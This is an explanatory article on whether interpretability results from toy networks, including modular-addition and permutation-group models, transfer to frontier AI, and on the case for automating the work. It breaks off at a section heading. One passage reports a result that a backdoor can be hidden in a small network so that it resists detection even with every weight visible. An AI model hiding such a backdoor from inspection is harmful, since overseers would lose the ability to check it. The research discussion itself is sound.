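# Does interpretability research on toy models transfer to frontier AI systems, or should the field automate instead?

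## The question and the terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a sentence or a photograph into an output. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many rounds until the outputs are good. No one designs the method the network ends up using, so researchers have to work it out from the weights, which is a bit like recovering a program's source code from its machine code.

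People most want such explanations for frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given date. These are also the hardest networks to explain, because they are enormous and usually only the developer has the weights. Much of the field has therefore worked on toy models, which are very small networks, usually trained on one artificial task, that researchers hope to understand completely. They also hope for transfer, meaning that a mechanism, concept or method found in a small network will hold or work in a much larger one. Other researchers doubt that it will, and would rather study large models directly and rely on automated interpretability, in which software, often another AI model, finds, describes or tests a network's parts in place of a human researcher.

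### Basic terms

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. The usual example is the curve detector. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of these neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each one becomes active when the image contains a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation. As the curve rotates, that neuron's activity gradually falls and the neuron for the next orientation becomes active. Features do not always correspond to single neurons. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* therefore defines a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, with the single neuron as the simplest case.

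A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. For example, InceptionV1 contains a car detector whose incoming weights favour windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, so its rule can be read from the weights. Olah and colleagues also set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their account of how it works. The handmade version behaved much like the original, which is stronger evidence for their account than a plausible interpretation of a diagram would be.

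The main network in *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) is a toy model in the full sense. It takes a pair of permutations of five objects as input and outputs the permutation that results from combining them. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs. The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and, going by the dimensions in the paper, about 142,000 weights.

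The researchers tested their explanation of the same network by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's activity to see whether its behaviour changes. According to their explanation, one component of the hidden layer's activity carried most of the answer. When they removed it, the network's loss (a measure of its error) rose from about two millionths to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the parts they had classed as noise did no harm and often improved performance. Ablation is a common check on an explanation's faithfulness, i.e. how closely it reproduces what the network does.

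The seed is the set of random weights from which training starts. Two runs that differ only in seed can produce different networks. Chughtai and colleagues trained the permutation network from 50 seeds. The trained networks most often relied on two of six possible mathematical building blocks, but some used more, and they did not always use the same ones.

### The universality hypothesis

If the seed alone can change what a network learns, a finding from one network may not hold in another. The expectation that it will is called universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Olah and colleagues proposed it as the last of three claims that they labelled speculative. They modelled the list on Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, and they note that his third was badly wrong.

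Their evidence came from vision. They had seen curve detectors, and a less obvious feature that responds to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). The same features appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the standard ImageNet collection. The essay calls this evidence anecdotal and describes what better evidence would require. Researchers would have to show that the very same features recur, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector can be active on nearly the same images without being the same thing. Then they would have to find the same pattern of weights between those features, over several layers, in each network. The comparison also covered only networks that classify photographs, and only features in the early layers, where most people already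 expected some agreement.

According to the essay, circuits research would continue if the universality hypothesis were false, but in a different form. If universality is true in the strongest sense, researchers can compile a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, they have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Similarly, if every species had cells with entirely different organelles, biologists would probably give up on cells in general and study a few species that mattered to them. Olah and colleagues also allow for intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over and researchers must learn others afresh for each model.

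### The argument for changing course

Three years later, Chughtai and colleagues used the hypothesis to argue about where the field should put its effort. Much of the work they reviewed had studied a single small model, sometimes with the stated aim of generalising to large ones. Wang and colleagues, for example, studied how GPT-2 small, an early and modest language model, completes one type of sentence, and examined no other model.

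The paper argues that if universality holds, what researchers learn from small models will carry over to the models that people use. If it does not, the field may be wasting a great deal of effort, and should instead interpret the important models directly or build tools that automate the work. The paper gives two slightly different versions of this argument. In the introduction, the authors concede that small models might teach some general principles even if universality is false, and they recommend a single programme of applying scalable, more automated techniques directly to the models of interest. In an appendix, they are blunter about the waste and present direct study and automation as alternatives.

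They split the universality hypothesis in two to find out which conditional applies. Strong universality is the claim that the same specific features and circuits arise in all similarly trained networks. Weak universality is the claim that networks share underlying principles but implement them in partly arbitrary features and circuits. Their experiments favoured the weak form. On their analysis, every network used the same general algorithm, but the building blocks varied from seed to seed. They say they did not explore whether any of this applies to larger models doing practical tasks.

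### Toy models and their critics

The most obvious advantage of toy models is that they take little compute to train, so researchers can train many of them. Besides the 50 permutation networks, Chughtai and colleagues trained 56 networks, using two architectures on seven related tasks with four seeds each. Nobody could train a frontier model that many times to see what the seed changes. With a toy model, researchers can also sometimes know all the possible answers in advance. For the permutation task, there is a complete mathematical list of the building blocks that a network using this algorithm could draw on, so the researchers could check which ones a given network had learned, but no such list exists for the tasks a language model performs.

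A checkable answer can still be wrong. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work and was by then at Google DeepMind, said later that year in The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* that other researchers had published a rebuttal, which he had not yet read, and that his team might have misunderstood the algorithm. As he acknowledged, this is embarrassing for the claim to complete understanding. Still, the network is small enough for anyone to retrain and analyze again, so critics could make their objection specific.

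Nanda's best case for toy models is instead that of induction heads. These components of language models find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it, so that after one "Neel Nanda" the model predicts "Nanda" after the next "Neel". Anthropic researchers, including Nanda, found them in a model with only two layers, and their follow-up paper reported them in models of up to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Nanda told The Inside View that he had since seen them in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla's weights are not public, so the larger figure rests on his statement in that interview. The two-layer model had also learned from ordinary text, as the larger models had. The finding therefore had to hold across a change in scale but no great change in the kind of data, whereas a finding about permutation networks would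 have to hold across both.

Nanda defends toy work only conditionally. In the same interview, he complained about people who write detailed research proposals about toy models but never include the step of checking real language models, which he called a crucial mistake.

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made the case against in a 2023 series of blog posts, the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, and in an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. Casper judges interpretability by whether it helps someone find and fix faults in a real system. By that standard, he said, the field was not reliably producing tools. His main objection is to the difficulty of the first step in explaining a network, which is coming up with a hypothesis about the program it implements. This looks to him about as hard as getting a computer to write programs from a specification or translate them between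 languages, which people have struggled with for a long time. He thinks the second step, testing whether the hypothesis matches what happens inside the network, is tractable. In his view, the field had made much of its progress by picking very simple problems, where hypotheses are easy to come up with.

This is a serious objection because it explains away the successes. Someone who could write a short program for a task already has a good guess about what a network trained on it might be doing. But people use deep learning for tasks that nobody knows how to program, and success on easy tasks is weak evidence that researchers can work out what a network is doing on those.

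Casper also complains that the rigorous results had come from skilled people working by hand on small systems. He told Filan that a bottom-up understanding of real systems would probably need a lot of automation, and elsewhere he called automated hypothesis generation the only kind of mechanistic work that the AI safety community should prioritise. Another of his complaints is about selection. Large networks contain so many neurons and weights that anyone who searches long enough will find a few that seem to fit together, and a paper about those few doesn't show what the rest are doing. Casper was thinking partly of the circuits in *Zoom In*.

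The complaint about selection is a weaker objection to toy models than it looks, because researchers can account for every neuron in a small network. Chughtai and colleagues did this for the 128 neurons in their main network and found that 119 served one building block, seven served another, and two never switched on. Cherry-picking neurons is a problem in work on large networks, but toy-model researchers can still cherry-pick the task. Casper's point holds there, because a task that happens to have an elegant mathematical solution is more likely to lead to a publishable explanation.

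Filan replied that a researcher looking for hypotheses is better off than someone writing a program from scratch, because the researcher has the task description, as many examples of input and output as anyone could want, and all the weights. Casper agreed that this would help in practice, though he knew of no proof that it removes the difficulty. Filan also suggested a more modest goal. Type checkers establish a few useful facts about a piece of code without explaining all of it, and a similar tool might flag suspicious parts of a network. Casper liked the idea but could not name good examples.

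Filan gave the most direct defence of toy problems in that conversation. He described a result, which he had discussed with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, on hiding a backdoor in a two-layer network. In the worst case, finding the backdoor is as hard as a difficult problem about graphs, even for someone who can see every weight, so even a small network can be unreadable. Filan concluded that people should try to build networks with a structure that makes them readable, and that toy problems may be where researchers learn which kinds of structure help. That would make toy models useful even if no circuit found in one ever turns up in a frontier model. It also depends on developers being willing to build such networks, and Casper expected some loss of performance in most cases.

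The two sides have always been closer than the phrase "automate instead" suggests. Casper told Filan that the field needs both basic science and engineering, and that he was arguing for a more even balance because most of the effort in AI safety was at one end. Automation also need not be total. A method scales well enough if it takes the same few weeks of human work for a network of a billion neurons as for one of a thousand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review that Chughtai, Nanda and Casper wrote with 26 others, says that many open problems must be solved before the field can deliver many of its scientific and practical benefits.

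### Gaps in the argument

The pair of conditionals sounds as if it covers every case, but there are some problems with it.

Universality, as researchers have tested it in toy models, is a claim about networks of similar size that learn the same task, whereas transfer to a frontier model is a claim about networks that differ enormously in size and training data. Neither claim implies the other. Small networks might all learn the same solution and still differ from every large one. Small networks may also learn different solutions because each has the capacity or need for only some of those available, while a large network learns most of them. In the one test of size they report for their permutation task, Chughtai and colleagues varied the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons, a factor of eight, and saw no noticeable effect on which building blocks the networks learned. Chinchilla has about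 half a million times as many parameters as their main network. They propose looking next for the GPT-2 circuit in the MultiBERTs, a public set of language models that differ in their seeds, but this would again compare similar networks.

Nanda treats the effects of seed and scale as separate questions. He told The Inside View that he would guess most of what a model learns stays fairly consistent if only the seed changes, but that he did not really know how making the model a hundred times bigger, or training it on a hundred times more data, would change what it learns.

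The argument from Chughtai and colleagues also doesn't say what to do under weak universality, even though that is what they believe they found. Under weak universality, a researcher who takes apart one small network learns a general principle and one or two members of a family of possible circuits. They report that their main network revealed two of the six in its family. The value of this knowledge depends partly on the size of the family. With six members and a theorem that lists them, 50 training runs can teach researchers a lot about the family. If the corresponding family for some language model skill had thousands of members and no theorem, a catalogue from small networks might never be useful. Nobody can determine the size of that family from the permutation task. Chughtai and colleagues advised researchers to check their findings in many models and build up the periodic table, which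 is closer to doing more of this work than to giving it up.

Finally, automating the work does not exclude using toy models. How large a network to study and how much of the study to hand to software are two separate decisions. A person can trace one circuit by hand in a large model, and a program can search a tiny one. Chughtai and colleagues did the latter themselves: Chughtai worked out the main permutation network by hand and then used what he had learned to automate the analysis of the others. Anyone who builds an automated tool for large models also needs some way to tell whether its output is true. In a large model there is usually no answer to compare it with, whereas a toy model can come with a circuit that researchers already know. A tool that fails there deserves little trust elsewhere. (Passing is weaker evidence, for Casper's reason: the test may be easy.)

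### Mechanisms, concepts and methods

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "transfer" for three things. One is the transfer of a mechanism, which happens when the same computation appears in a much larger network. Induction heads are the obvious candidate, but Chughtai and colleagues note that different circuits can produce them in different language models. A researcher who knows what the component does in a small model may still have to work out how it is implemented in a larger one.

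A concept transfers when an idea that researchers formed or sharpened on small networks correctly describes large ones, even if the details differ. One example is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Olah and colleagues introduced the term to describe InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron for cars and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Researchers at Anthropic later reproduced superposition in a very small artificial network, in which the overlapping directions formed geometric figures such as triangles and tetrahedra. Nanda told The Inside View that he would bet against most of those figures appearing in real models. He did expect real models, like the toy one, to use superposition more when features are rare.

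A method developed on small networks transfers if it also gives correct answers on large ones. A method can fail to carry over even to a new task in networks of about the same size. Before the permutation work, Nanda and other colleagues had used Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into waves, to explain a network that adds numbers on a clock face. When Chughtai and colleagues moved to permutations, they found Fourier analysis too specific to addition and had to replace it with a more general tool, though ablation carried over without trouble.

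Mechanisms, concepts and methods depend on universality to different degrees. Predicting a particular circuit in a frontier model from a small one requires something like strong universality, which must also hold across scale. For a concept, weak universality may be enough. A method such as ablation needs neither, because it tests what a given network does and assumes nothing about other networks. The conclusion that toy work is wasted if universality fails therefore applies mainly to mechanisms. A predicted mechanism is either present or absent, but a loose enough concept will seem to fit any network, so the claim that a concept transferred is the easiest of the three to make and warrants the most suspicion.

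Checking any of this requires access to the larger model's weights. Nanda could look inside Chinchilla, a 2022 model, because he worked at DeepMind. He told The Inside View that to study a larger model, he would have to persuade someone at OpenAI to look inside GPT-4.

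## Group composition in small networks

The study of the permutation network built on an earlier study of a network that adds. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers start again at 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The transformer had one layer. It took in two numbers and an equals sign and gave each of the 113 possible answers a score, or logit. The highest-scoring answer is its prediction. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

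### Addition as rotation

The trained network adds by rotating. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The first weights turn each number a into an angle of 2πka/113, in the form of a cosine and a sine. The whole number k is the frequency, i.e. how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle.
2. The middle of the network combines the cosines and sines for a and b using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b.
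3. For every possible answer c, the last weights compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns, which happens only when c is the right answer.
4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the results.

A smaller case can be worked by hand. Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, where the answer should be 2, and use frequency 1 only. The score for each c is 2cos(2π(7 − c)/5). (The factor of 2 makes no difference to which answer wins. It comes from the matrix version of the algorithm below.)

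| Candidate c | 7 − c | Angle, less whole turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 144° | −1.62 |
| 1 | 6 | 72° | 0.62 |
| 2 | 5 | 0° | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 288° | 0.62 |
| 4 | 3 | 216° | −1.62 |

The result is c = 2. No step explicitly subtracts 5 from 7, because a full turn of the circle has the same effect.

With 113 candidates, a single frequency scores the right answer highest, but only by a small margin. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.990, so adding the two frequencies separates it clearly from the right one. An answer that is wrong by 16 has a high cosine at both frequencies, but its cosine at frequency 52 is well below zero. The main network used five of the 56 distinct frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

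Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the trained network. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons in the hidden layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula involving a single frequency. Ablation gave the most direct evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, whereas removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

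The network first memorised its training examples, and for thousands of passes through the data it did badly on the pairs held back from training. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on those pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the circuit for this algorithm had been growing gradually while test performance looked flat. Accuracy jumped when weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, removed the memorised solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a similar explanation, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one and the two differ in how efficient they are under weight decay.

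An appendix already contains a hint about universality. The researchers trained four more networks that differed from the main one only in their random seeds. All five used the rotation algorithm with three to five frequencies each, but no two shared more than one frequency. Networks with two layers, and networks that added modulo 53 or 109, also used versions of the algorithm. Replacing weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made more difference. The networks that generalised then used five to nine frequencies, and their weights were much less tidy.

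### From rotations to matrices

Addition modulo 113 and the shuffling of five objects are both groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. One element must do nothing, every element must have an inverse that undoes it, and in a longer combination it must not matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. Swapping the order of two elements may change the result. It makes no difference in addition, but two shuffles done in the opposite order generally give a different arrangement.

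A representation of a group assigns a square matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. For addition modulo 113, the matrix for a number can be a 2 × 2 rotation, with one representation for each frequency. A representation is irreducible if it does not break down into smaller ones. Irreducible representations are the "building blocks" of the permutation network.

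The group of all 120 permutations of five objects, S5, has seven irreducible representations. One of them assigns the number 1 to every element and is useless for computing anything. The other six are:

- sign, with one dimension, which assigns +1 to a permutation made from an even number of swaps and −1 to one made from an odd number
- standard, with four dimensions, which is essentially the set of matrices that shuffle five coordinates, less the one direction that no shuffle changes
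- standard-sign, also with four dimensions, which is the product of the two above
- two representations with five dimensions and one with six.

The list is complete, because a theorem requires the squares of the dimensions to add up to the number of elements in the group, and 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 is 120.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a network can compose the elements of any finite group in three steps. A representation ρ assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each group element a.

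1. The input weights turn the elements a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The output weights hold the matrix of the inverse of every candidate answer c. For each c, they compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab) times ρ(c⁻¹), which is the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹). This is the score for c.

If c is the right answer, then abc⁻¹ is the identity, the element that does nothing. Its matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so in d dimensions its trace is d. No other matrix in the representation has a trace this large. Multiplying any element of a finite group by itself enough times gives the identity, so some power of every matrix in the representation is the identity matrix. Each matrix's d eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales certain special directions, are therefore numbers of size 1, possibly complex.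 The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed d, and it equals d only if every eigenvalue is 1, in which case the matrix is the identity. For a 2 × 2 rotation the trace is twice the cosine of the angle, so the addition algorithm is a special case.

A single answer scores highest if the representation gives every element a different matrix. The sign representation does not, and on its own it leaves 60 of the 120 answers tied for the highest score. Adding it to the standard representation still widens the right answer's lead. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer that is wrong by a single swap scores 2. The sign representation gives the same two answers +1 and −1. With equal weights, the right answer totals 5 and the highest total for any wrong answer is 2, so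 the lead grows from 2 to 3.

Multiplication in the second step is awkward for these networks because each neuron can only add up its inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Four neurons are enough for the sign representation. If s and t are the signs of the two permutations, the neurons take in s + t, −s − t, s − t and t − s. Adding the first two outputs and subtracting the last two gives 2st. Chughtai and colleagues read this calculation directly from the weights of the main network's seven sign neurons. They did not give a similar neuron-by-neuron account of the 119 neurons for the standard representation, so the explanation is incomplete at its hardest step. They showed that the product of the two 4 × 4 matrices is present in those neurons' activity and that the network depends on it, and they expected the multiplication to work in a similar way.

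### Evidence from the main network

If a network uses the algorithm, its scores will be sums of characters, where a character is the trace of a representation as a function of the group element. Chughtai and colleagues could test this without looking inside the network. In the main S5 network, the sign and standard characters together explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and the other four contributed nothing. When the researchers kept only the part of the scores that these two characters describe, the test loss fell by 70%.

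They also found that each set of input weights, which could have used 120 independent directions, used only 17. That is what the two representations need, since a 4 × 4 matrix has 16 entries and a 1 × 1 matrix has one. From the hidden layer's activity they recovered the matrices themselves, with almost no error. Then they removed the predicted components one at a time:

| Component removed | Loss afterwards |
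|---|---|
| None | 0.0000024 |
| Sign product, from the hidden layer | 0.0009 |
| Standard product, from the hidden layer | 7.55 |
| Sign character, from the scores | 0.0006 |
| Standard character, from the scores | 7.23 |
| Both characters, from the scores | 7.60 |

Random guessing among 120 answers gives a loss of about 4.8. The network therefore cannot do the task without the standard representation. Without the sign representation, its loss is hundreds of times higher but still very small.

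### Seven groups and more than a hundred networks

To test universality, Chughtai and colleagues trained 56 networks on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five objects (S5) and of six, and the 60 even permutations of five objects (A5). Half were simple networks with one hidden layer and half were one-layer transformers. The table lists the representations that the networks for S5 and A5 learned from each of four seeds, in the order they learned them. Letters distinguish representations of the same dimension.

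| Run | S5, simple network | S5, transformer | A5, simple network | A5, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sign, standard-sign, standard, 5-dim. A | sign, standard-sign | standard, 3-dim. A, 3-dim. B | 3-dim. A, 3-dim. B |
| 2 | sign, standard | sign, standard-sign | standard, 3-dim. A, 3-dim. B | 3-dim. A, 3-dim. B |
| 3 | sign, standard, 5-dim. B | sign, standard | 3-dim. A, 5-dim. A, standard | 5-dim. A, 3-dim. B, 3-dim. A |
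| 4 | sign, standard | sign, standard | 5-dim. A, 3-dim. A, standard, 3-dim. B | standard |

The first and last transformers for A5 have no representation in common, although they had the same design, task and training recipe. The number of representations also varied, and it differed consistently between the two designs. On addition modulo 113, the simple networks used between 10 and 15 frequencies and the transformers three or four. The transformers had more parameters, so a larger network did not simply learn more of the available circuits. (The comparison mixes size with design, so it says little about size alone.)

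Across 50 runs on S5, sign and standard were the most common representations, and networks that learned only two typically learned this pair. Standard-sign and the two 5-dimensional representations appeared less often, all three at about the same rate, and the 6-dimensional representation never appeared.

The researchers guessed that networks would tend to learn simpler representations, and used the number of dimensions as a rough measure of simplicity. For S5, they expected no representations with more than four dimensions, because four are enough to tell all the permutations apart, but networks commonly learned 5-dimensional ones. Networks also learned the standard representation more often than standard-sign, which has the same number of dimensions and, according to the paper, performs better for a given total size of weights. Networks therefore tend to learn representations with fewer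 dimensions, but not consistently.

In the S5 runs, networks consistently learned the sign representation early. The main network learned it after about 250 passes through the data, while the standard representation took about 50,000. Later representations did not appear strictly in order of dimension, and one of the simple networks for six objects learned a 5-dimensional representation first and never learned sign. Some networks with a small hidden layer lost sign late in training, which made room for a higher-dimensional representation, so the representations researchers find can depend on when in training they examine the network.

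### How strong the two conclusions are

Chughtai and colleagues' case against strong universality is very secure in this setting, because a few clear exceptions refute a claim about all similarly trained networks, and the A5 transformers provide them. The different representations these transformers learn cannot be the same feature under different names, since no renaming of the permutations turns a 4-dimensional representation into a 5-dimensional one. A defender of strong universality might still argue that the different frequencies in the addition networks are the same feature, since multiplying all the numbers by a suitable constant turns any frequency modulo 113 into any other.

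The evidence for the weak form is less clear in other networks than in the main one. The 84.8% was the best result among the four simple S5 networks in the table. In the other three, the characters explained 39% to 60% of the variance in the scores, and about half was typical for groups in which order matters. The paper attributes the shortfall to the neurons' imperfect multiplication, which leaves unwanted terms in the scores. The ablations support this explanation for the simple networks. In all 20 of those trained on groups in which order matters, the loss fell when the researchers kept only the hidden-layer components that the algorithm uses.

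The same check sometimes gave poor results on other networks. One transformer trained on addition modulo 118 had a test loss of less than a millionth, but the loss rose to 1.01 when only the components identified by the automated analysis remained. That is still far better than guessing, but it means the analysis had missed something the network needed. The analysis also looked for one known algorithm, so it could measure how well that algorithm fitted but could not propose a different one. Other researchers have since disputed the account of these networks.

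Later mathematical work partly explains why the seed matters. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network, with the outcome determined by their initial size and alignment. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for any finite group. In two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation. If the order of composition does not matter in the group, every useful representation is equally likely to win. This fits a suggestion by Chughtai and colleagues that a network's initial weights might be used to predict what it will learn.

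However, the theorem does not explain why a network ends up with so few representations. If each of 512 neurons were assigned one of 56 frequencies at random, nearly all the frequencies would appear, but the first addition network used five. The theorem covers networks trained on the complete table of answers, whereas that network was trained on 30% of it, with weight decay.

Theory has partly revived the strong form on the order of learning. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin et al., 2026) shows that two-layer networks that start from almost zero weights learn one representation at a time and tend to learn lower-dimensional ones earlier. When the task is to combine two elements and the inputs have the usual encoding, the paper's formula ranks the representations of S5 by one over the square root of the dimension: 1 for sign, 0.5 for both 4-dimensional representations, 0.45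 for the 5-dimensional ones and 0.41 for the 6-dimensional one. The 50 runs showed roughly this pattern, with sign well ahead and the others close together.

Marchetti and colleagues call this a form of strong universality and say that the order was hard to detect because the effect is subtle for two inputs. The effect grows when a network has to combine longer sequences. Still, a rule about order is much weaker than the claim that all networks end up with the same circuits, and this rule gives no reason to expect networks to prefer standard to standard-sign. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) still presents mathematicians with the general problem of determining which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data.

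### A periodic table, and its reach

The main S5 network had learned only two of the six circuits, so studying it more closely would not have uncovered the other four. This is why Chughtai and colleagues want researchers to build their periodic table of features from many networks. They also say that checking many networks may be relevant to auditing. In two of the four S5 transformers, an auditor who knew only the main network's two circuits would recognise only the sign circuit, which cannot do the task alone.

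The paper's claim that studying many more models revealed all the different mechanisms seems too strong, since none of the S5 networks it reports learned the 6-dimensional representation. The periodic table's entry for that representation comes from mathematics, not observation. Because Chughtai's automated analysis relied on what he had first worked out by hand, the table shows that automation can extend an explanation to new networks, but not that it can find the explanation in the first place.

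A more general form of the mechanism transferred from addition to permutations, as did ablation and the method of tracking a circuit during training. All of this transfer was between toy models. The largest was the simple network for permutations of six objects, which had about 526,000 weights, going by the dimensions in the paper. DeepMind's Chinchilla has more than 130,000 times as many parameters, and frontier models have advanced well beyond it since 2022. Chughtai and colleagues did not test larger models or practical tasks. Automated methods seemed necessary to Nanda and colleagues because their analysis of one small network took a great deal of manual effort, and larger models have bigger and more numerous circuits. Other groups have since looked for the rotation algorithm in large language models that do arithmetic, and Marchetti and colleagues cite several reports of related features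 in them.

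## Later explanations of the same small networks

Within a year, other researchers had proposed competing explanations to both the rotation account of addition and the matrix account of permutations. They could train the same kinds of network, read every weight and try every input, so the disagreement was not due to missing information.

### A second algorithm for addition

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They called the rotation algorithm the Clock and found that some of their networks used a different procedure, which they named the Pizza.

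Both algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle. The Pizza algorithm then takes the midpoint between the two inputs, which usually lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. The midpoint of 8 and 8 is at 8 o'clock, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and every other pair with that sum also has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on.

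In symbols, let w be 2πk/p, where k is the frequency and p the modulus. The midpoint of a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

Its direction gives half the angle for a + b, so the network still has to double the angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for these neurons: one neuron passes on the positive values and a second, with its signs reversed, passes on the negative ones. The Clock algorithm needs multiplication instead. The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

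- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Because of the extra factor, the Pizza algorithm does badly when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 5 and 11 add up to 4, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks reduce the problem by using several frequencies, since two numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

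The architectures differed in attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input position contributes to the result. Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they held constant, restricting each network's input to one circle at a time. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Its accuracy also fell to zero at particular values of a − b, whereas the ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

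Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Networks with less attention tended to learn the Pizza algorithm and those with more tended to learn the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable but does little to improve attention.

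Neither algorithm describes most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed their test for a circular arrangement of the inputs. The test was strict, but some of the networks that failed it clearly did something else, such as arranging the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The researchers left these networks for later study.

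### Cosets instead of matrices

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the permutation experiments with the same network design. Apart from the sign representation, they could not find the tables of matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had described, or any evidence that the hidden layer multiplied matrices. They concluded that the networks use cosets.

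A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations of five objects that keep the object in place 5 there. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset. The subgroup in this example divides the 120 permutations into five cosets of 24, according to where the object in place 5 ends up.

In Stander and colleagues' example, one neuron helps detect whether two permutations, applied one after the other, move the object in place 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves the object to place m, and the second moves whatever is in place k to place 1, so the object reaches place 1 only if m = k. The first permutation contributes 2m − 6 to the neuron's input and the second contributes 6 − 2k. The total is 2(m − k), which is zero only when the two places match. The neuron also outputs zero when the total is negative, so the network uses a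 second neuron with the signs reversed. Both neurons output zero if the object reaches place 1, and otherwise one of them outputs a positive number. Answering the same question for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing place identifies the combined permutation.

This mechanism produces almost the same scores as the matrix algorithm. A candidate answer c scores well if it shares many cosets with the true answer ab. For the subgroups in this example, the number of shared cosets is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place. This equals the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, and the standard character is that number minus one. The correlation between scores and characters that Chughtai and colleagues reported therefore supports both accounts equally.

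Stander and colleagues found better evidence in the neurons. S5 has 156 subgroups and S6, the permutations of six objects, has 1,455, so they could test every neuron against every subgroup. In 128 networks for S5 and 100 for S6, more than 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them at all. Removing the few exceptions left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. They also replaced the neurons' usual rule, which discards negative totals, with an absolute value. This should help if the coset account is right, because each neuron can then separate zero from everything else. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which they say the matrix account does not predict.

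Their account also changes which networks count as the same. Some circuits use the subgroup of ten permutations that corresponds to the symmetries of a pentagon. Which of the two 5-dimensional representations these circuits relied on varied between runs. Chughtai and colleagues' method would list them as different circuits, but Stander and colleagues say they behave identically. Part of the variation between seeds that counted against strong universality may therefore come from describing circuits by representation rather than by subgroup. This can't explain all of the variation, because networks also build circuits from different subgroups.

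### Explanations tested by proof

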